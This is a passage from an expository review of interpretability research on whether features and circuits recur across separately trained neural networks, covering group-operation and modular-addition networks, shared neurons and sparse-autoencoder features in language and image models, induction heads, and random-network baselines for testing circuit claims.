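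This account predicts that networks should do better with the absolute value than with ReLU. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative sums as well as for a sum of zero, so it misses some cases in which the object ends up elsewhere, while the absolute value would catch them all. When Stander and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value in trained networks, accuracy stayed perfect and the error measure used in training fell, which the matrix account does not predict. They also showed that much of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For instance, the network's scores would correlate with the matrix formula even if the network only counted the cosets that ab and c share.

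In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts. They studied sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For example, the standard representation of S₅ has a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and reordering the five objects that S₅ acts on reorders the vectors in the same way. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights take this form exactly when they come from a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets, which are the properties the two earlier accounts had described. Both teams had therefore identified a real property of individual neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together.

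Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test than ablation. They turned each explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy without running every input. A good explanation should make the proof faster than checking all the inputs and bring the guaranteed accuracy close to the true one. For 45 of their 100 networks, their own explanation gave a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time of a full check. For about half of the networks it gave no guarantee, and many of these lacked part of the predicted structure. The coset explanation gave no guarantee for any network, although a more skilful translation into a proof might do better.

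They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the effects were in the same direction. This is a serious problem for a catalog because the test for recognizing an entry's circuit would normally consist of such interventions, and a network could pass it without containing the circuit.

### Why some members are more common

The choice of representations is less arbitrary than it first looked. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that S₅ networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues explain this by the number of neurons each requires. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in a suitable set. The smallest such set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so their circuits need 25 and 100 neurons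 respectively. Across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often the networks learned the representation.

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, went further and proved that, under idealized conditions, a two-layer network learns the representations one at a time in a predictable order. At each stage it picks the remaining representation with the highest value of

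‖x̂(ρ)‖^(q+1) / (C·n)^((q−1)/2)

Here n is the dimension of the representation, q is the number of operations the network has to combine, and ‖x̂(ρ)‖ measures how strongly the input code expresses that representation. C is 1 if the representation is real, as all those of S₅ are, and 2 otherwise. In the simplest code, which gives each operation its own input, the numerator is 1 for every representation, so lower-dimensional ones come first. With two operations, the values for dimensions 1, 4, 5 and 6 are 1, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.41. With five operations, they are 1, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. The smaller relative differences with two operations may be why Chughtai and colleagues, who used two, saw no strict order.

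Marchetti and colleagues regard this as a form of strong universality. The proof assumes that training starts from weights close to zero and that neurons use polynomials instead of ReLU. The formula also gives the two four-dimensional representations of S₅ the same priority, so it cannot explain why real ReLU networks tend to learn one rather than the other. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) develops a related theory for arbitrary finite groups. But *Math for AI safety* (2026), a list of problems for mathematicians, still lists predicting which representations a network will learn, and with what probability, as an open problem.

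### One algorithm for all of modular addition

If the clock and the pizza are different algorithms, even weak universality fails for modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their data differently.

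McCracken and colleagues start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A prime number such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but McCracken and colleagues think that networks do something similar. Each frequency places the numbers around a circle in a different order, and each neuron responds to a run of neighbours on its circle, which they call an approximate coset. The runs for different frequencies overlap at the right answer.

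A small number of frequencies should be enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network picks m frequencies at random, the correct answer will beat every other by more than δm with probability at least p, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, p = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies suffice, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. A modulus ten times as large needs only eight.

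The researchers tested this on MLPs and on clock and pizza transformers with one to four layers. The number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus n, except in MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. The researchers do not know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so sharply. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing neurons with such idealized waves did not reduce accuracy across a wide range of training settings. Later transformer layers also needed some more complicated waves.

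Largely the same team later challenged the clock more directly. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the input to the first MLP layer across hundreds of networks trained to add modulo 59. The points for all pairs of numbers should form a circle if a network uses the clock and a filled disc if it uses the pizza. They found the disc in both kinds of transformer, including two trained networks downloaded from Zhong and colleagues. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

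They also tried an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. It produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions to describe. They count the torus and the disc as one class because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc.

This work makes the two kinds of transformer look much more alike, but not identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the clock network's activity also depends on a − b, but Zhong and colleagues had measured that its scores depend on a − b far less than the pizza network's do. The two networks may share an intermediate step but differ in how thoroughly later steps remove the effect of a − b.

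### What the abstract description leaves open

Any two networks match if the description is loose enough. For example, "adds correctly modulo 59" describes every network that has learned this task, but doesn't explain how any of them does it. The more networks a description covers, the more important it is to ask what observation would contradict it.

The abstract algorithm partly passes this test, because some of the claim could have been false. The neurons might not have followed simple waves, and the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus, as it does in the one exception. But some of the claim is true by definition, because an approximate coset can be a run of any length, and a ReLU neuron driven by a single wave is always active on one unbroken run. Once researchers know that the neurons follow waves, finding that they respond to approximate cosets adds no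 evidence.

McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate coset circuits for every group. Their own experiments covered only modular addition. For reorderings, they relied on work by Stander and colleagues, whose explanation Wu and colleagues found to be incomplete. McCracken and colleagues left the many groups between these two cases for later work.

The abstract version is quite useful for lookup. A researcher who reads it knows to break the activations down into waves, roughly how many frequencies to expect, and that the particular frequencies will differ between networks. But it leaves out too much to be a good explanation. It does not distinguish a network that is equally sure of 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 from one that barely gets 2 + 6 right, and only the latter is likely to fail when noise disturbs its activations. *Math for AI safety* makes a similar point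 about group composition, where two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs because they learned different algorithms.

Weak universality therefore holds for these tasks if circuits are described more abstractly, but such descriptions predict less about individual networks. Biologists faced a similar trade-off with gene circuits, where many different structures can perform one function. A catalog entry for modular addition could avoid some of this loss by recording the shared algorithm and listing the details that vary, such as the frequencies and the dependence on a − b, so that researchers can measure them in each new network.

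Such an entry is possible because mathematicians had already listed all the irreducible representations of these groups, so researchers knew every member of the family before they examined a network. Nobody has a list like that for the features of English text or photographs.

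## Which features and circuits recur in separately trained models

Researchers who study models of photographs or text have no list of possible features, so they have to compare trained networks to see what matches. They have compared features far more often than circuits, because matching two features only requires running the same inputs through both networks. Matching circuits also requires working out how the parts of each network depend on one another.

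### Features in image models

The least disputed case is the first layer of an image model. Olah and colleagues call it widely accepted that networks trained on natural photographs learn Gabor filters there. These filters detect edges and stripes at a particular angle and spacing. For later layers, their evidence was curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which they illustrated in four models. They also saw some low-level features in InceptionV3, in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects, and in simple networks they repeatedly trained from scratch. They left open whether such features were typical or exceptional.

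Five years earlier, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had put numbers on the question. They trained four networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. All four classified about 59% of test images correctly. For each unit in one network, the researchers then looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Many units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5:

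| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Some of these mismatches arise because the networks divide the same information among their units differently. Li and colleagues could predict a first-layer unit quite well from an average of 4.7 units in the other network, and a second-layer unit from an average of 2.5. They concluded that small groups of units represent the same information in both networks even when no single unit matches. But in the three later layers, combinations of units also predicted poorly, and the researchers could not explain why.

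In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 image models and found that more complex features also recur. For each model, they measured how similar its second-to-last layer made every pair of 22,248 images, then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension lists how strongly each image expresses some property. Because every list covers the same images, the researchers could match dimensions between models with completely different designs. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its counterparts in the other 161 models, corrected for chance.

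The most universal dimension scored 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of a single model typically agree at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions are well short of identical. Human raters saw no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by an object or concept, such as animals or food, sometimes together with visual appearance. Differences in architecture, training data, training objective, size and accuracy did not explain which dimensions were universal.

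Mahner and colleagues also found that dimensions unique to one model contribute about as much to that model's overall pattern of similarities as universal dimensions do. A catalog of shared features would therefore be fairly easy to read, but it would omit much of what each model represents.

### Neurons in language models

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for universal neurons in GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed up with the same method:

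1. Run the same text through two models and record the activation of every MLP neuron on every token.
2. For each neuron in the first model, find its highest correlation with any neuron in the second.
3. Mix the second model's neurons together at random and find the highest correlation again.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first. If the difference is above 0.5, count the neuron as universal.

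Random mixtures of neurons carry much the same information as the neurons themselves, so the third step subtracts the mixtures' correlation to leave only the agreement between individual neurons.

Nandan and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training. On average, 4.7% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.7% (about 2,100 of the model's 36,864) were universal three quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons were universal with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6.

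When the researchers ablated these neurons, the model's predictions changed substantially. They also reported that ablating all the other neurons had very little effect. Taken literally, the second result would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. The first result is more credible, and work on other models supports it. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) also found that ablating shared neurons sharply reduced performance.

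Dravid and colleagues compared four families of language models (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5) with up to about 30 billion parameters. They built on *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which had matched units across image models. Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart by correlation. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so its counts are not comparable with those from GPT-2 small. Applied to pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, it gave these results at the end of training:

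| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches between two runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The same comparison shows that shared neurons appear early in training. The 160M models had 97 matches before training and 5,192 after 1,000 of 143,000 steps. The number then fell to about 3,200 by step 25,000 and stayed near there. Nandan and colleagues took their first measurement a quarter of the way through training, by which time their models had probably also gone through most of this rise and fall.

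Between families, the number of shared neurons also grew more slowly than the models. It followed

R = c · x^α

where x is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many shared ones, and the shared fraction falls by 60%.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition between features. Suppose a network has N neurons, and its features decline in importance as r^(−β), where r is a feature's rank and β is greater than 1. The network has a limited budget, proportional to N, for giving features neurons of their own. Each bit of extra purity helps a feature less than the last, so the best way to spend the budget is to make feature r this pure:

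s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1

Features ranked below the cutoff r₀ have no neuron of their own and stay in superposition. The purities of the features above the cutoff sum to an amount proportional to r₀^β. This sum must equal the budget, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. Two networks can match a feature neuron for neuron only if both have a fairly pure neuron for it. Each network mixes the remaining features in its own way.

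This account predicts that shared neurons become more selective as models grow, and measurements by Dravid and colleagues agree. For example, a single shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B picked JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. A JavaScript neuron without a counterpart in the other family scored 0.09, barely better than choosing at random. This is one hand-picked pair, but it suggests that recurrence could help researchers find neurons worth cataloguing. Dravid and colleagues warn that shared neurons don't capture all shared computation, since models may also share attention heads, circuits or features spread over many neurons.

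### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare features that individual neurons don't capture. Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) trained them on different language models and, according to Nandan and colleagues, found significant alignment between the features.

It is less clear how far to trust such comparisons. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same model learn dictionaries that differ in many features, so a feature that appears in model A's dictionary but not in model B's may still exist in B. Training a second autoencoder on A would show how often features go missing for this reason, and a comparison between models is not meaningful without that figure.

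Another approach is to train one autoencoder on several models at once, so that the models share one dictionary of features. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this for image models and found features for curves, crosses, keypads and objects seen from above in all of them. Other features were active only in one model, DinoV2. This training favours features that every model has, because they reduce the total error most, so it is good for finding shared features but not for estimating what fraction of all features are shared.

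A feature that two models share will usually point in a different direction in each. The weights that read from and write to the residual stream can compensate for a rotation of the whole space, so the direction of a feature is arbitrary. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared different training runs of a two-layer transformer and of Pythia-70m, and found that the feature directions matched only after one model's space was rotated to fit the other's. Li and colleagues had seen something similar in the early layers of image models, where the same small subspaces recurred with different axes. A catalog entry therefore has to describe inputs that reveal the feature, rather than only list a direction, so that researchers can find the direction again in each model.

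### Induction heads

The best evidence for a recurring circuit concerns induction heads. Given the text "grey heron saw grey", an induction head attends to "heron" and raises its score as the next token. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks the position of "heron" as following "grey". The induction head needs this mark because the starting vector for "heron" contains no information about the token before it.

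Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) proposed that this circuit produces most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models of every size they studied with more than one layer, this ability improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. Ablating the heads also reduced the ability in small models without MLP blocks, but the evidence for large models was mostly indirect.

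Later work changed the account of what the heads do. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention patterns on a random 50-token sequence that appeared twice in the input.

They compared these heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. Suppose a prompt lists words with their opposites. If a researcher shuffles the answers, the model can no longer identify the task from the examples. Replacing a function-vector head's output with its average output on intact prompts then makes the model more likely to give the right answer.

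Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads separately, each time sparing the top heads of the other kind, and tested whether the models could still learn a task from ten examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The results differ because the two teams used the term "in-context learning" for different abilities.

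Many function-vector heads also began as induction heads and changed during training, but no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt think their results challenge strong universality, because the relative importance of the two kinds of head shifts with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally for learning from examples. A catalog entry based on small models could therefore describe the wiring of induction heads correctly but mislead researchers about their importance in a larger model.

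The role of induction heads also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with models that gained layers during training or ran some layers more than once. Both alternatives relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, especially far into a long text, although function-vector heads still mattered more for learning from examples. Induction heads may also depend on other parts of the model. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing a group of "context matching" heads reduced how much induction heads learned from context.

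The wiring seems more stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traced the circuit for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers kept only the connections that appeared under all five kinds of input tested. These connections fit the two-step mechanism, and they gave the correct token 0.72 to 1.07 times the probability that the full circuit did.

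Different tests for the same circuit can give different results, as they did for Pythia-160M, one of those five models. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) gave it random sequences containing a repeated pair of tokens and found "no measurable induction circuit". The model predicted the repeated token much worse than random guessing would. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did find the circuit in this model, so the random sequences were probably a poor test for it.

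### Attention heads in retrained models

Induction heads might recur unusually reliably because their function is so simple. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore compared all the attention heads in small language models, regardless of function. They trained 26 model designs from different random starts, with 50 runs for most designs and five for those the size of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other run, then averaged those similarities.

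In a typical eight-layer model, the average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper designs. Li and colleagues had also found the fewest matches in the fourth of five layers. This is a problem for a catalog because researchers would expect to find the more abstract steps of a computation in the middle layers.

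Heads in deeper models also matched better across runs when the researchers trained with AdamW, a common method that keeps weights from growing too large, than with the older method Adam. The models performed about equally well either way, though.

Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the two on different scales, so the size of the gap means little. Their measure for the stream also ignores rotations, so their result is compatible with the finding that features match only after a rotation.

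### Other circuits in several model families

Comparing families is harder than comparing runs of one design, because the models have different numbers of layers and heads. Venkatesh avoided matching heads one to one and instead asked how many a researcher must ablate to do 80% of the possible damage to a task. The tasks were the name tracking from the Mary and John example, induction, and recall of facts such as the capital of France. For models of similar size, the results were:

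| Model | Name tracking | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values, the numbers that determine what other positions can find and copy. In Qwen2.5, several heads share one set, so disabling that set disrupts them all. But the two families also differ in their training data and methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

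The single heads in Qwen2.5 may not be circuits for these tasks. In both Qwen2.5 models in the table, the most important heads for name tracking and factual recall are in the first attention layer. Ablating a head that early could damage any computation that follows. Venkatesh's controls ablated heads elsewhere in the model, so they cannot rule this out. Measuring how the same ablation affects unrelated tasks would be more informative.

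The results for Pythia are easier to interpret. The most important name-tracking head is in layer 8 of 12 in the smallest model, layer 12 of 24 in the next and layer 16 of 32 in the largest. Relative to the model's depth, it stays at or somewhat past the middle. Venkatesh describes it as moving deeper with scale, but its relative position would be more useful to record in a catalog.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) directly compares the structure of circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and reports 52% to 82% similarity. The researchers caution that a substantial part of the structure is specific to each architecture, and that claims of universality would need much broader evidence. Arithmetic is also a favourable case, since they found circuits for natural language more spread out and harder to divide into parts.

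*Beyond Patching* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M on about a dozen tasks. The tasks fell into nearly the same groups in both models, with separate groups for comparing numbers, matching verbs to subjects, recalling facts and resolving pronouns by gender. But the components that many tasks shared were in early layers in GPT-2 and in middle to late layers in Pythia. The groups were also less distinct in Pythia, where the measurements were noisier.

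The main result of Wilam's *What, Where, and How* (2026) is a split of this kind. The study compares two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. For a construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam found the neurons active in every prompt containing a loop, then removed those also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, as in a comment. The fraction left measures how much of the circuitry belongs to the construct rather than the word.

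The answer to whether the models matched depended on the question:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which constructs have circuitry of their own? | Similar rankings, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust |
| In which layers is it clearest? | About 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek |
| How does it build up through the layers? | An early spike for keywords such as "import" in Qwen, and a smooth late rise in DeepSeek |

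Wilam concludes that universality holds for content but not for how models organise it. A list of constructs from one model is therefore a reasonable guide to another, but a probe tuned to a particular layer is not. The evidence for shared content is weaker than "universality" suggests, because two models can rank constructs similarly without having similar circuits for any of them. Wilam also found that the measure depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, and this ambiguity is the same for both models because it comes from the programming language.

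Wilam tested causation only for Python in the Qwen model, so the comparison between the models rests on correlations. Ablating a construct's neurons had a clear expected effect for four constructs and a marginal one for two, but did not have the expected effect for "break". Ablation had no measurable effect for constructs with very few neurons.

### How many circuits, and in what models

These studies support only a short list of mechanisms that researchers have found in more than one family of language models:

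| Mechanism | Families | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Qwen2.5 | Attention patterns and the effect of ablation |
| Function-vector heads | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 | The effect of restoring or ablating heads |
| Name tracking | GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 | Which heads matter |
| Factual recall | Pythia, Qwen2.5 | Which heads matter |
| Modular arithmetic | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama | The structure of the circuit |

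A sixth candidate is the successor head, which maps an item in a sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites Gould and colleagues (2024) as showing that such heads appear in multiple large language models.

The count is therefore about half a dozen, but fewer qualify under a stricter standard. Function-vector and successor heads are single parts, not whole circuits. For name tracking and factual recall, comparisons between model families show which heads matter but not whether they carry out the same steps. Researchers have found the same sequence of steps in several families only for induction. None of these comparisons meets the standard Olah and colleagues set in 2020 of showing the same features connected by the same weights in many models.

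The models studied are also small. The largest that Yin and Steinhardt, Venkatesh, and Wilam examined have about 7 billion parameters, and the comparison of shared neurons stops at roughly 30 billion. Companies generally do not publish the sizes of the most capable models, but open-weight models reached a trillion parameters in 2025, more than 140 times 7 billion. These large models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token, so the difference in computation per token is far smaller. The behaviours studied are simple too, and Venkatesh notes that nobody yet knows whether the pattern in those three circuits extends to circuits behind deception or the pursuit of goals.

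## Chance baselines for circuits in neural networks

Finding a similar circuit in two models means little until researchers know how often they would find one by chance. Suppose 1% of attention heads pass some recognition test by accident. If heads pass independently, the chance that at least one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads passes is 1 − 0.99^144, or 76%. In a model with 1,024 heads, at least one accidental pass would be almost certain. Recurring circuits therefore need a baseline, as motifs did, and the biological dispute showed that the result depends heavily on what the baseline holds fixed.

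Interpretability researchers can build a chance baseline by filling a transformer with random weights and studying it with the usual tools, whereas biologists can't grow a bacterium with randomly wired genes.

### What to compare a circuit with

There are four main candidates:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | The architecture and the test inputs | Everything the network learned |
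| Random circuits of the same size | The trained network and the number of edges in the circuit | Which edges the circuit contains |
| The same architecture trained on scrambled data | The architecture, the training method and any statistics that survive the scrambling | The structure that the scrambling destroys |
| Rewired graphs | The number of edges at each node and, in stricter versions, the order of the layers | Which nodes the edges connect |

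An induction circuit continues a repeated sequence. If untrained transformers lack this circuit, training must have produced it. If random circuits in the same trained model cannot continue the sequence, the researcher's choice of heads was not arbitrary. Training on scrambled data can help to find what causes the circuit to form. Shuffling the words within each training text destroys almost all repeated phrases but keeps the same words in each text, so if induction heads still formed, repeated phrases could not be the reason. This baseline requires a new training run for every comparison. Rewired graphs only help with claims about wiring, such as the claim that a pattern is unusually common.

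*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test for comparisons of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis reported meaningful brain activity. The test applies one method to the real network and to B randomized networks, then calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

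Twenty randomized networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the lowest possible value is then 1/21.

The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomized copies.

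A third experiment kept the trained starting vectors of Pythia-160M and randomized only the later layers. The starting vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the locations of named places, and they still explained about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained model clearly beat this baseline in its final layers. Much of what looked like a learned map of the world was already present before the first layer, which a comparison with guessing would not have revealed.

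### Features in untrained transformers

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they drew every weight at random with the same mean and variance as in the trained model. In another, they randomized the weights the same way but kept the trained token embeddings. In a third, they used the weights Pythia had before training. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn afresh each time a token appeared.

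For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature. It then used the description to predict which tokens in other examples would activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the prediction scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models.

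One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, because any passage contains only a few of the many things a text could mention. Suppose a token's vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many possible features and is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, and only the feature directions differ. An autoencoder can therefore find much the same features after a random layer as before it. In toy experiments, random layers with nonlinear functions sometimes made the data look sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

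The range of tokens a feature responded to did distinguish the trained model from its randomized versions. Features from the randomized versions usually responded to one token or a few, whereas the trained model's features responded to a wider range in later layers. This matters for recurrence because two untrained transformers could both have a feature for the token "river". If two trained models share that feature, the match is weak evidence of what they learned. A shared feature that responds to many different descriptions of rivers would be much better evidence.

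The paper first appeared as "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The later title is fairer, since Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also discuss two earlier studies that found a difference. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the wider gap in small models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the input the way a rare word is.

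A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. It compared normal autoencoders with three restricted kinds. One had fixed random feature directions, another had fixed random weights for detecting features, and a third could adjust its random directions only slightly. The third kind scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and did about as well at editing facts in the model.

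These results are less damaging than they sound. The slightly adjustable directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values, but training could still move them a long way toward real features. For example, adding 0.8 times a starting direction to 0.6 times a perpendicular feature, both of unit length, gives a direction that meets the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model tested typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The stricter baselines did worse. With fixed random directions, one type of autoencoder explained 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% after normal training.

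Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew which features the data contained. They mixed 3,200 features, some common and some rare, into 100 dimensions. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. A catalog built with these tools could therefore contain many recurring features and still miss most of the rare ones.

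Comparison with untrained models supports the claim that individual neurons recur across networks. Dravid and colleagues found far fewer matching neurons between two models before training than after it, so the architecture and the input text alone explain only a small share of the matches.

### Random circuits of the same size

A circuit can also look convincing because a trained network contains many subgraphs that do a task fairly well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two were artificial circuits that programmers had built into a transformer with hand-written rules. The other four came from trained models: an induction circuit, the name-tracking circuit from the Mary and John example, one that completes a date range with a later year, and one that predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

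Three strict tests compare each circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the rest of the network's performance has no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge matters more than edges from a path that the researchers add to the circuit at random.

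The results were:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name tracking | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed the minimality test failed by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit, and about a fifth of those in the name-tracking circuit, with little effect on how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. The two circuits that passed came from very small transformers, so the table does not show that large models contain minimal circuits.

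A more lenient test compares each circuit with 100 random ones. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until it reached the desired number of edges. The name-tracking and later-year circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

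It is quite easy for a circuit to beat random circuits, even ones that contain most of the model. Suppose a task needs 50 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 0.9. It will contain all 50 only 0.5% of the time, and losing one may be enough to break it. Shi and colleagues expected random circuits to perform as well as the published circuit about as often as they contained it, and their measurements broadly fit this. The test rules out luck as an explanation for a circuit's performance, but a circuit with many unnecessary edges can still pass. For three of the four circuits, ablation also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the full model.

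All of these tests concern a single model. To test whether a circuit recurs, researchers would have to search for it in a second model, then repeat the search in randomized versions of that model, allowing the same choices of heads, layers and thresholds. This comparison is needed because a flexible search could find a match almost anywhere.

### Feed-forward loops in attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that one feature in an attribution graph often influences another along several paths of different lengths. They pointed out that this pattern is called a coherent feed-forward loop in Alon's taxonomy of biological motifs. A transformer's design favours this pattern whatever the model learns, so finding it does not by itself show that cells and language models have developed the same building block.

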